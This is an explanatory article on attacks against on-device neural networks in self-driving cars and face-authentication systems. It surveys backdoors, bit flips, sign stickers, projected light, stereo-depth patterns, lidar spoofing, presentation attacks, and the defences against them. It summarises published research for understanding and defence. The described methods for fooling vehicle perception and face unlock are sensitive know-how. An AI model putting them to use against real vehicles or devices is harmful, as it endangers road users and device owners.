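# Security of deep-learning systems in self-driving cars, face authentication and medical diagnosis

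## What are these systems, and which two protections are they said to have?

Some self-driving cars, phones and medical devices contain a deep neural network, a program that turns sensor data such as a photograph into a result such as "stop sign" or "this is the owner". A system that runs its network on the device that collects the data, rather than in a data centre, is called an edge system. Two protections recur in research on how an attacker could make an edge system give a wrong result. The first is read-only deployment memory, which means that nobody can rewrite the stored, finished model in normal use, because either the hardware makes rewriting impossible or a lock prevents it. The second is in-house data management, which means that the developer collects, labels, stores and uses the training data under its own control. Researchers mostly treat both protections as assumptions in a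 threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can reach.

### What a deep network computes

A network that sorts inputs into classes is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) uses the traffic-sign reader of a self-driving car as its running example and writes the function as f(x), where x is the input as a list of numbers. Here the input is a photograph of a sign, scaled to 200 by 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 120,000 entries. The network processes this list in layers, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple further operation to the sums and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces one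 score per class, and the class with the highest score is the result.

Training sets the weights. The developer gathers examples with the correct label attached, runs the network on them and measures the error with a loss function ℓ, which is large when the result lies far from the label. A training program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss most steeply:

θ′ = θ − τ∇ℓ

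Here θ is the full set of weights, θ′ the set after the step, ∇ℓ the slope of the loss and τ the size of the step. The program repeats this over all the examples until the loss stops falling. The weights come from the examples, not from an engineer's description of, say, a stop sign. Anyone who can corrupt the examples can therefore influence the weights, and nobody can check a network just by reading its weights, as one would read ordinary program code.

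Inference means running the trained network on a new input to get a result. The weights stay fixed, and the work takes far less computing power than training. Developers therefore often train a model centrally on powerful machines and run it on small devices, as Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) describe in *SoK*, their survey of edge systems.

Training programs usually store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Small chips process integers faster than floating-point numbers, and short integers need less memory, so developers often quantise a model before release. In 8-bit quantisation, each weight becomes one of 256 integers from −128 to 127. If the original weights lie between α and β, the step size is s = (β − α)/255, and a weight a becomes a/s + p, rounded down, where p is the integer that represents zero. With weights between −1 and 1, the step size is about 0.0078, p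 is 0, and a weight of 0.5 becomes 63, which the device converts back to about 0.494.

The rounding usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but a corrupted digit can reduce it more. A bit flip changes one stored binary digit between 0 and 1. The chip stores 63 as 00111111, and a bit flip in the leading position turns it into −65, or about −0.51. *BARE-AI* (2026), a study of bit-flip attacks, covers weights in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit formats, held in DRAM outside the processor chip or in SRAM or cache on it. DRAM and SRAM are both working memory, the rewritable memory into which a device copies a model to run it.

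### Why the network runs on the device

The most obvious reason to run these systems on the device is to avoid delay. A car that has to brake for a pedestrian cannot wait to send a picture to a data centre and get an answer back, and it may have no connection in a tunnel. Wingarz and colleagues add that a central service is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Privacy is another reason, especially for faces and medical readings, because data that stay on the device do not pass through anyone else's computers.

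Local inference keeps the inputs private but exposes the model, and the chip that runs it, to anyone who can get hold of the device, as Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*. Data centres have guards and locked doors, but Sen and Dasgupta (2026) note in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that edge devices often stand in public places, and that their limited processing power, memory and energy rule out some of the more demanding defences.

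### Safety, security and what an attacker gains

Engineers commonly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against adversaries. Wingarz and colleagues prefer a wider sense of safety that includes social harm, and they note that the word is often used more narrowly in machine-learning literature to mean dependability when something fails. The distinction matters when judging rare failures. Suppose a certain pattern of light and dirt makes a sign reader fail once in a hundred million frames. A safety engineer may accept that rate, but an attacker who discovers the pattern can paint it on a sign, and the reader may then fail every time a car passes.

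In a car, an attacker gains control over a dangerous machine. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) give the example in *VECODI* of an object detector whose results trigger the brakes. Someone who can falsify those results can prevent braking or cause it. Hommes and colleagues consider a sign reader that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign chosen by the attacker, which they rate as more dangerous than missing the sign.

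An attacker who fools face authentication gains access to whatever the face unlocks. An arbitrary error is of little use here, because the network has to mistake the intruder for one particular enrolled person, or at least for someone with permission to enter. In medical diagnosis, the attacker gains influence over treatment. Kiri and colleagues mention remote analysis of electrocardiograms, where hiding an abnormality delays help and inventing one triggers an unnecessary intervention.

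Researchers report two figures from their experiments. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that give the result the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the network gets right. An attacker who has tampered with a model wants clean accuracy to stay high, because a drop would reveal the tampering.

### Adversarial examples, backdoors and data poisoning

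An adversarial example is an input altered so that an unmodified network gets it wrong. If y is the correct class of x, the attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit on it. Researchers set the limit low enough that a person still sees the same stop sign. Without a limit, swapping in a picture of another sign would also meet the definition. Wingarz and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way a network generalises from its training examples, which leaves "pockets" of inputs on which it behaves in ways nobody intended.

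A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a network err only when a chosen trigger is present. Here the network itself, or the machinery that runs it, has to change. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, write the triggered input as

x′ = (1 − m)x + md

In this formula, d is the trigger pattern, such as a small red square, and m is a mask that is 1 where the trigger's pixels replace the original ones and 0 everywhere else. In one experiment by Warnecke and colleagues, the trigger is a square of 30 by 30 pixels on an image of 200 by 200, or 2.25% of its area. The backdoored network gives the right class for x and the attacker's class for x′, so testing it on ordinary pictures does not reveal the backdoor. Amgain and colleagues give the example of a face recognition network that accepts an unauthorised person as an authorised one when the trigger is in the picture.

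Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained network misbehaves. It may reduce accuracy overall, cause errors on a few classes or create a backdoor. *BadNets* (2017), an early account of backdoors, describes a customer who outsources training to a party that creates a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training set. Attackers can also create backdoors without changing the training data. *ROBBIN* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that come from poisoned datasets from those that an attacker creates later by changing weights in working memory while the device is running.

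An adversarial example requires no tampering with the data or the weights. A copy of the weights does make one easier to compute.

### Four attacker profiles

How much any protection is worth depends on who is attacking. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, define four profiles, ordered roughly by the access that each requires:

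- A1, input and query access. The attacker can choose inputs, such as the scene in front of a camera, and observe the outputs that the device exposes by design.
- A2, software control. The attacker controls an application, the operating system or a driver outside the part of the device that its makers treat as trusted.
- A3, device capture. The attacker holds a device and can read its storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and attempt limited fault injection, which means disturbing a chip's power, clock or electromagnetic surroundings so that it computes wrongly.
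- A4, laboratory access. The attacker can also open the chip's packaging and probe the circuits inside.

The profiles do not form a strict ranking. A program can cause some hardware faults without anyone touching the device. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits in DRAM by accessing neighbouring memory rows very often. And someone who steals a phone does not automatically control its trusted part. Oesch and colleagues also want every security claim to state the limits on the attacker's queries, time, equipment and captured devices. They treat supply-chain compromise as a separate scenario, and their main scenario for a captured device assumes that the model's owner and release process are trustworthy.

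Real intruders may not need the more specialized skills. According to the same paper, hackers accessed 150,000 live Verkada cameras, which ran AI on the device, in 2021 after the company had neglected strong passwords, encryption and network controls.

### The path of one stop-sign image

When a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, its camera sensor turns light from the sign into a grid of numbers. According to *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), an attacker can interfere at this point in two ways, by changing hardware such as the sensor or by changing an object in the world, such as the sign.

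The sensor link then carries the frame to the car's computer. A camera wired directly to the computer gives an attacker fewer openings than a program that accepts pictures over a computer network, but *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017) warns that attacks are still possible because the sensor itself can be compromised. Software on the computer scales the frame to the size the neural network requires and writes it into working memory.

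The next component is the accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built for neural-network arithmetic. On the commercial platform that Warnecke and colleagues studied, the accelerator shares an external memory with the main processor and is too small to hold a whole model. It therefore fetches the weights and input for one layer at a time over a data bus, buffers them in its own memory, and computes. The weights and the image are combined only in the accelerator. After the last layer, the software picks the class with the highest score, in this case "stop", and the driving program brakes.

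A fault anywhere along this chain can change the outcome, even if it doesn't affect the network's own computation. Oesch and colleagues note that a correctly working chip cannot prevent tampering with the image before inference or with the result afterwards. Kiri and colleagues consider malware that bypasses the network and reports a forged result.

### The path of the model

Long before the car is on the road, someone photographs signs and labels the pictures. The developer trains a network on them, often starting from a model that another organisation has published and adjusting it to the new task, which is called fine-tuning. The developer then quantises and compiles the network. For the smallest devices, *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers* (2021) describes the last steps: the developer exports the weights, encodes them in a format that suits the chip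 and uploads them to its read-only memory with the inference program.

That memory is usually flash, which *MinUn* (2022) describes as a "reprogrammable *read-only* memory". It is "read-only" in the sense that the running program only reads it. At start-up, many devices perform a secure boot, a check that allows only software signed by the manufacturer to run.

Where the weights are held during inference depends on the size of the machine. On the microcontrollers in *MicroNets* (2020), they stay in flash, and only the activations occupy working memory (SRAM). Moving the weights into SRAM as well made inference about 1% faster. Phones and larger computers copy the model into their larger main memory, usually DRAM, so the weights in use are a rewritable copy of the protected ones.

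The table marks the points that each protection should cover, going by its definition.

| Point on the path | In-house data | Read-only memory |
|---|---|---|
| Image: sign, camera and sensor link | no | no |
| Image: scaling and working memory | no | no |
| Image: accelerator and driving decision | no | no |
| Model: collecting and labelling data | yes | no |
| Model: training | yes, if the starting weights are also the developer's own | no |
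| Model: quantisation and compilation | no | no |
| Model: storage on the device | no | yes |
| Model: loading into working memory | no | only the copy from which the device loads |

### The case for relying on both

The usual kind of backdoor consists of particular weight values, which an attacker can introduce during or after training. In-house data management prevents this during training by keeping poisoned examples out of the data. Read-only memory prevents it after training, since even malware in full control of the operating system (profile A2) cannot overwrite the stored model. If both protections hold, the device starts each time with exactly the weights the developer tested, so the test results remain a fair guide to its behaviour on ordinary inputs. The protections also don't slow inference or increase its energy use, which is an advantage on devices that cannot run heavier defences.

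Secrecy also gives some protection against adversarial examples. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* puts preventing access to the model and the dataset first among its ways of preventing attacks, because some attackers need the data to construct their inputs. But according to the same paper, attacks that need only the ability to run the model are very hard to stop without severely restricting the model's use.

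The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) endorses in-house development for critical applications. It says that most backdoor threats, though perhaps not all, should disappear if the provider itself collects and validates the data, trains and tests the model, and maintains both securely. It does not claim the same for adversarial examples, which arrive through an input that the provider does not control. It also describes a majority vote among several models from separate sources as a more practical defence than in-house development.

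Researchers who develop attacks also support this view. In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues present an attack that flips bits in memory while a victim fine-tunes a model. They concede that ordinary backdoor attacks, whether through poisoned samples or ready-made poisoned models, are ineffective "when both data and models have been verified in advance", and that reloading the weights from storage can undo faults in working memory. These concessions carry more weight than a defender's assurance would, because the researchers have good reason to stress how much an attacker can do.

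Both protections apply only under certain conditions. Keeping data in-house does not verify it. A developer can own a dataset for years without checking it, and one who fine-tunes a published model does not verify that model by guarding the new data. Reloading a model helps only from the moment it happens. A car that loads its model in the morning and drives until evening runs all day on the copy in working memory.

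Designers of defences often take related security conditions for granted. Kiri and colleagues, for instance, assume a trustworthy model provider and a working secure boot, and they exclude fault injection from their threat model. According to Warnecke and colleagues, the usual view among researchers requires the integrity of both the input and the model, and assumes a trustworthy chip. This is more demanding than in-house data and read-only memory, which concern only the model.

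## How can an autonomous vehicle's perception be deceived?

Anyone who can reach a road sign can alter it, and neither of the two protections covers the sign. A misread sign may change what the car does, depending on the rest of the driving system, which compares many frames and often readings from several sensors before it brakes or steers.

### From sensor readings to objects and distances

Perception is the part of a driving system that identifies what is around the car. In camera images, a detector network draws a box around each object it recognises and attaches a label and a confidence score. Cameras are cheap and show colours and lettering, but a single picture does not directly measure distance, so the system has to estimate it from size and perspective or by comparing pictures from two cameras.

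Lidar measures distance directly by timing the echoes of infrared laser pulses. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres at the speed of light, so the object is 30 metres away. Many echoes form a point cloud, in which another network detects the shapes of cars and people. Radar uses radio waves. It also measures speed and works in fog and rain, but its picture of the surroundings is coarser.

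Combining the sensors is called fusion, and Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, describe two main ways of doing it. In early fusion, the system projects the lidar points onto the camera image before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system then matches the results. It projects the lidar box B onto the image and compares it with the camera box C:

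overlap = area(B ∩ C) / area(B ∪ C)

If two bounding boxes overlap by more than a set threshold, the system treats them as one object. A tracker then follows each object from frame to frame, and a planner predicts where the object will go and chooses the car's path.

### Why a changed scene is enough

Training uses calculus to work out how to change each of a network's weights to reduce its error. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use the same calculus to work out how to change each pixel of the input to increase the error.

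A simplified example shows why small changes can be enough. In it, the sign reader's 120,000 input values range from 0 to 1, and a single layer computes the score for "stop" using weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Changing every input value by 0.01, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 120,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 12. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. A network can therefore cope well with dirt and camera noise but still fail on a calculated change. Real networks have many layers, but they often respond in much the same way to small changes around a given input.

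An attacker on a road cannot set individual pixels in a camera's image, and the camera may not register a 1% change in brightness. Physical attacks therefore make larger changes to a smaller area, which people can see but are likely to ignore.

### Surviving changes of angle, distance and light

A pattern calculated for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by optimising over many views at once, a method they call expectation over transformation. They looked for the altered object x′ that maximises

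E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ E[distance(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original object, y* is the wrong class the attacker wants, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or camera noise. E is the average over these transformations. The first term rewards a pattern that gives the wrong class in most views, the second penalises visible differences, and λ sets the balance between them.

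To test the method on real objects, the researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make an image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was misclassified that way in 59 photographs. An alteration that has to work across a wider range of views generally has to be larger, which makes it more visible.

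### Stickers on signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar method to full-size road signs. They optimised the alteration over photographs of real signs and simulated changes, confined it to patches that looked like graffiti or abstract art, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They built the two sign classifiers they attacked and had full knowledge of them. The classifiers were 91% and 95.7% accurate on unaltered images.

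In stationary tests, the researchers photographed a stop sign bearing black and white stickers from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The first classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photo. They then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, using a smartphone camera, and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. Against the second classifier, similar stickers worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from the moving car.

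The researchers measured these rates on pictures they had cropped to the sign by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. With partly random cropping, the average rate at which the attack produced the intended wrong class fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other. Some results were also close. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the first classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 37% and the stop sign 31%.

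The cropping led to an early dispute. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data shared by the sticker researchers and found that standard detectors, which locate signs as well as naming them, still recognised the stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did work on a detector. Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed limit signs, made without inside knowledge of a commercial car's recognition system, consistently fooled that system in real driving. This was the first such result on a commercial sign classifier, but it came from one car.

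*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put the pattern on the camera lens instead of the sign, using a sheet of faint dots that affects every object in view. Lane detection is vulnerable too. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which a pattern resembling dirt on the road shifted the detected lane to the left, and the lane-centring system steered to follow it.

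### Projected light

An attacker can shine light on a road sign to make a car's vision system misclassify it. The light leaves no trace on the sign, and the attacker can switch it on for one particular car. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone review, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the system classified it as an 80 km/h sign.

GhostStripe, another attack in the survey, exploits the fact that many camera sensors read their rows of pixels one after another. If a lamp shining on a road sign flickers very fast, it is on for some rows and off for others. People see steady light on the sign, but the camera records stripes across it. The survey also describes retroreflective patches, which reflect a car's headlights back towards its camera. They work at night and are inconspicuous by day.

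Attackers can also aim light at the camera itself. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) demonstrated projected patterns that create false objects or alter real ones. The attack uses lens flare, the ghost images that bright light leaves inside a lens, and the camera's automatic exposure control. A moving car makes aiming harder. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier laser attacks needed constant adjustment, which made them difficult to use in real time, and presents a real-time defence against laser attacks on cameras.

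### Stripes and stereo depth

Stereo cameras estimate distance from the small difference between two pictures. If the cameras are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object that appears d pixels further left in one picture than in the other is at a distance of

Z = fB / d

To find the disparity d, the system takes a small patch of the left picture and looks for the best match along the same line of the right one. Stripes make this search unreliable because a patch one stripe away matches almost as well as the correct one. Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the distance B between the cameras is 0.3 metres. An object 15 metres away then has a disparity of 20 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 15 and 25 pixels fit almost as well, so the system could place the object 20 or 12 metres away.

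The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack that makes a vehicle misjudge distance. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi at the university, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern can have this effect if it is in the right place. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement shows that the effect occurs on a real vehicle but gives no success rates or errors in metres.

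Other experiments suggest that not every repeated pattern works. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a plain repeating pattern hardly affected the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. Xing and colleagues then optimised the gaps between the pattern's elements as well, and report that the resulting patches misled two leading stereo networks and a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

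*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) shows that an attacker can deceive stereo depth estimation without optimising individual pixels if the patch's pattern has many hollow areas, repeated blocks and sharp edges. In the physical tests, a ground vehicle with cameras 1.8 metres above the ground and 0.3 metres apart drove towards printed patches and stopped 2 metres away, recording about 144 image pairs per test. The vehicle had no lidar, so the researchers had to calculate the "true" depth from images too, which makes the measured errors less certain.

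An attacker may also want an object to seem further away. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with a texture that makes it blend into the background of the depth map. The researchers tested the texture with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car slowed down and changed lanes to avoid a vehicle ahead with an ordinary surface. The texture removes the depth information that this manoeuvre relies on.

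### Lidar and attacks on more than one sensor

Paint and lettering do not affect lidar, but an attacker can send it false echoes. In the first security study of lidar perception in self-driving cars, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to make a false obstacle appear just in front of a car by firing laser pulses at its sensor. Adding false points at random was not enough, because the network had to recognise them as an object. When the researchers optimised the points' positions, about 75% of their attempts succeeded.

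*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) demonstrates that a mirror can deceive lidar without any electronics. The laser pulse bounces off the mirror, hits another object and returns by the same route. The sensor calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror, where there may be nothing.

Fusing camera and lidar data should make these attacks harder, because a false lidar obstacle has no counterpart in the camera image. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) confirmed that simple lidar spoofing could not disrupt this fusion, but they designed another attack that could. The box drawn around an object in a camera image shows its direction but gives little information about its distance, because everything in the pyramid-shaped region behind the box, called a frustum, projects to the same part of the image. False lidar points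 in a real car's frustum therefore match the image but make the car appear to be at the wrong distance. All eight perception algorithms the researchers tested were vulnerable, including those that used fusion.

In *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (2026) presented a new attack vector on lidar and cameras at the VehicleSec symposium in Baltimore. An attack on both types of sensor matters for fusion, because comparing two sensors helps only if at least one is right or they are wrong in different ways. Khan and colleagues attacked both sensors, in simulation only, by coordinating an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar echoes. This produced phantom objects that the fused system detected with high confidence.

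### What happened on commercial cars

Most of these experiments tested a network or a research platform. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tried published sign attacks on the recognition systems of commercial cars. The attacks succeeded much less often overall than the researchers had expected, but a published attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars.

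One likely reason for the low overall rate is that many commercial systems, once they have recognised a sign, store the result until the car has passed the sign's location. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker has to succeed in every frame from the moment the sign becomes readable.

Whether stickers on a stop sign deceive a car depends partly on how the car combines its readings from successive frames. In the drive-by test by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers worked in 84.8% of frames. Suppose that a car classifies 20 frames on its approach, that it reads "stop" whenever the stickers fail, and that the frames are independent. If a single "stop" reading is enough for the car to recognize the sign, the stickers would succeed 0.848²⁰, or about 4%, of the time. If the car instead takes a majority vote among frames, as Eykholt and colleagues expected, the stickers would succeed more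 than 99.9% of the time. Successive frames resemble one another, so neither figure is a forecast, but the same stickers could have very different success rates against two cars with the same network.

Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to see a sign that does not exist. If a false sign works in only 10% of frames and one recognition is enough, the chance of at least one success in 20 frames is about 88%. Requiring several recognitions in a row would lower that chance. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind that uses an image generator to produce patterns that sign-recognition systems take for real signs but that look harmless to people.

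Attacks also succeed less often on real cars than in the laboratory because the attacker usually doesn't know the car's network. A pattern optimised for one network may work on another, but less reliably. Keeping the network secret therefore seems to have given the manufacturers in the NDSS tests some protection, although the 2019 result on a commercial car shows that secrecy is not enough by itself.

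Tracking over time filters out errors that come and go, but it helps little when the cause of the error stays in view. A striped surface, for example, remains ambiguous in every pair of stereo images. A false obstacle close to the car may need to persist only briefly, because the system has to brake before it can collect much more evidence. These attacks are more likely to work outside the laboratory than an attempt to hide a sign throughout a long approach.

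There has been too little road testing to put numbers on this. Most of the 48 studies reviewed by Khan and colleagues relied on recorded data or simulation, and only some included physical tests. Tsuruoka and colleagues, in a demonstration in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025), say that whole driving systems are tested in simulation mainly because of cost and safety. They built a test car with open-source driving software to make up part of the shortage of physical testing.

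### How well the defences work

Sensor fusion is the defense with the best experimental support against attacks on a single sensor. In *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), attacks that changed only the camera data had little effect on safety because the fused system took its distances mainly from lidar. Attacks on the lidar data did much more harm for the same reason. A system that relies mainly on one sensor therefore has less redundancy than its number of sensors suggests. The attacks were less successful when the system monitored for disagreements between the sensors and tracked objects separately in each sensor's data before combining the tracks.

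Researchers often recommend fusion without testing it. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of 48 studies proposed defences that used several sensors or fused their data, and criticised the lack of experiments showing that fusion would stop the attack in question. Fusion also doesn't help when only one sensor provides the relevant information. Lidar can confirm that a flat panel stands beside the road, but the car needs the camera to read the number printed on it. To check a sign against an independent source, the car has to use a map or data from an earlier drive.

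Consistency checks look for results that cannot all be true. For example, a car cannot jump ten metres between frames, and a pedestrian pictured on a billboard has no depth. The University of Florida researchers built such a check into stereo matching. Their software recognises repeated patterns and prevents the algorithm from choosing a wrong match. They also modified AI models to respond differently to these patterns. They tested both changes in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university's announcement does not quantify the improvement.

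Calipari and colleagues have also developed PRISM-D, which detects tampering with images from car cameras while the system is running. Slight, fixed differences in sensitivity between a sensor's pixels leave a kind of fingerprint in every picture, so PRISM-D can check whether a frame came from the genuine camera. This check exposes a forged frame but not stickers on a sign, because the genuine camera took the picture of the sign.

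Robust training, or adversarial training, puts attacked inputs into the training itself. Instead of minimising the ordinary loss, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

max ℓ(f(x + d), y), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

For each example, the program searches for the most damaging change d within the limit, then adjusts the weights to cope with it. This protects best against the kinds of change the developer anticipated. Small pixel changes, reflected sunlight and false lidar points are very different, so a network trained on one may still fail on another. Rampazzi prefers to repair the underlying depth calculation rather than keep adding examples of difficult patterns.

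Researchers at the University of Wuppertal compared four lidar detectors to find out whether the latest, more accurate ones were also more robust to attack. Their results suggest that a better benchmark score does not guarantee a safer car, according to IZMD's *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026).

### Inputs that stay writable

Even if a driving system's weights were etched into the chip, almost everything else it uses to decide would have to stay in rewritable memory, where new camera frames, lidar points and radar readings continually replace old ones. Malicious code with access to that memory can change the data after the sensor has recorded them correctly. *What Would Trojans Do?* studies such code inside the sensing system, under the realistic assumption that it can access only part of the data and must keep to the sensor's data format. An attacker can also electrically disturb the signal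 between camera and computer, without running any code.

The system combines these frames with slower-changing information. It uses a calibration matrix to align the lidar with the camera, and timestamps to pair measurements from the same moment. If either is wrong, the system can put an object in the wrong place even when the sensor data is correct. Maps show where lanes and signs should be, and satellite positioning locates the car on the map. Khan and colleagues list false positioning signals among the attacks that can lead to severe navigation errors. Checking a speed limit sign against the map can reveal a forgery, but only if the attacker hasn't also changed the map. The manufacturer needs a way to update the map when roads change.

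An attacker can also corrupt the information a car has stored about its surroundings. The tracker stores the objects it is following, and sign recognition stores the signs it has detected. A false sign stored this way can influence the car after the pattern that caused it has gone out of view. Some experimental systems also accept observations from other cars by radio, which lets an attacker send false observations without going near the targeted car's sensors.

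### Accidents, errors and real attacks

Self-driving cars also misperceive things when nobody is attacking them. Gupta and Passerone mention a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, and a self-driving Uber that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Both are evidence of the limits of automated driving, not of tampering. Khan and colleagues note that companies reported 617 crashes involving automated vehicles to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but this count covers crashes of every cause and doesn't show how many, if any, resulted from attacks.

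It can be hard for an outside observer to tell an error from an attack. A striped fence can produce the same false depth as a pattern chosen to deceive the car, which is why Rampazzi calls the stereo weakness a safety problem as well as a security problem. A sticker gives investigators some evidence of intent, but an attack with light may leave only the recorded frames, if the car kept them.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone outside research deceiving a driving network in traffic. People do use similar techniques to avoid being identified by roadside surveillance cameras, which do not steer cars. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (August 2026) describes a car wrap meant to confuse cameras made by Flock, a company whose systems identify passing vehicles. Its designer, Bill Swearingen, also makes patterns for clothing,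 and Tsui (2026) writes in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* that they can hinder some surveillance algorithms. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) covers number-plate stickers with a similar purpose, whose use could lead to a jail sentence in Florida.

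## How can face authentication on a device be deceived?

A manufacturer does not know who will buy a device, so the owner has to enrol their face before the device can recognise it. The device then stores a numerical description of the face, called a template. Every later decision depends on the template, the neural network and the camera image. An attacker can therefore deceive the device without altering the network, by controlling the image or changing the template.

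### From a face to a yes or no

Much of the public evidence concerns Windows Hello, the sign-in system of Microsoft Windows. Microsoft says that 85% of Windows 10 users have adopted it but has not disclosed how many of them sign in with their face (Tsarfati, 2023, *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery*).

Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* describes how Windows checks a face. A lamp next to the lens gives off near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red, and the camera takes a picture in that light. The picture therefore looks much the same in a dark room as beside a window. Software finds the face, locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and checks that the person is facing no more than 15 degrees away from the device. A liveness check, also called presentation attack detection, tests whether the camera is seeing a living person or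 a picture or mask.

The software also converts the face into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Microsoft describes its vector as a histogram of the differences between light and dark around the landmarks. Other systems use a deep network such as ArcFace, trained to give similar vectors for pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors for pictures of different people. At enrolment, the software converts the face in the same way and stores the vector as the template. Microsoft keeps no picture of the face. People who sometimes wear glasses may need to enrol both with and without them.

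To compare a new vector b with the template a, many systems calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom line is the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the template is (3, 4) and the new vector is (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A stranger's vector of (−3, 4) gives 7/25, or 0.28. The device accepts the face if the similarity reaches a threshold τ. With τ at 0.6, it would accept the first face and reject the second.

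The choice of threshold determines which errors are more common. Suppose that the owner's scores average 0.8, that strangers' scores average 0.2, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error rates would then be:

| Threshold | Owner rejected | Stranger accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.63 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 117,000 |

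The last row resembles Microsoft's figures for a device with one enrolled user, which are a false acceptance rate below 1 in 100,000 and a false rejection rate below 5%. When several people enrol on the same computer, a stranger could match any of several templates by chance, so the software raises the threshold.

The false acceptance rate measures only how often the system accepts random strangers who show their own faces. An intruder who holds up a good picture of the owner can score almost as high as the owner. A threshold high enough to reject the picture would also reject the owner, so the system needs a separate liveness check.

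### Showing the sensor a false face

A presentation attack puts something false in front of a genuine camera. The biometrics researcher Sébastien Marcel lists examples such as printed photographs, pictures and videos on a screen, projections onto a surface, and a face printed on a T-shirt. Such attacks predate most of the systems now in use. *Biometricks* (Deeg, 2018) lists work going back to 2009, including a 2016 project that built virtual head models from people's public photos.

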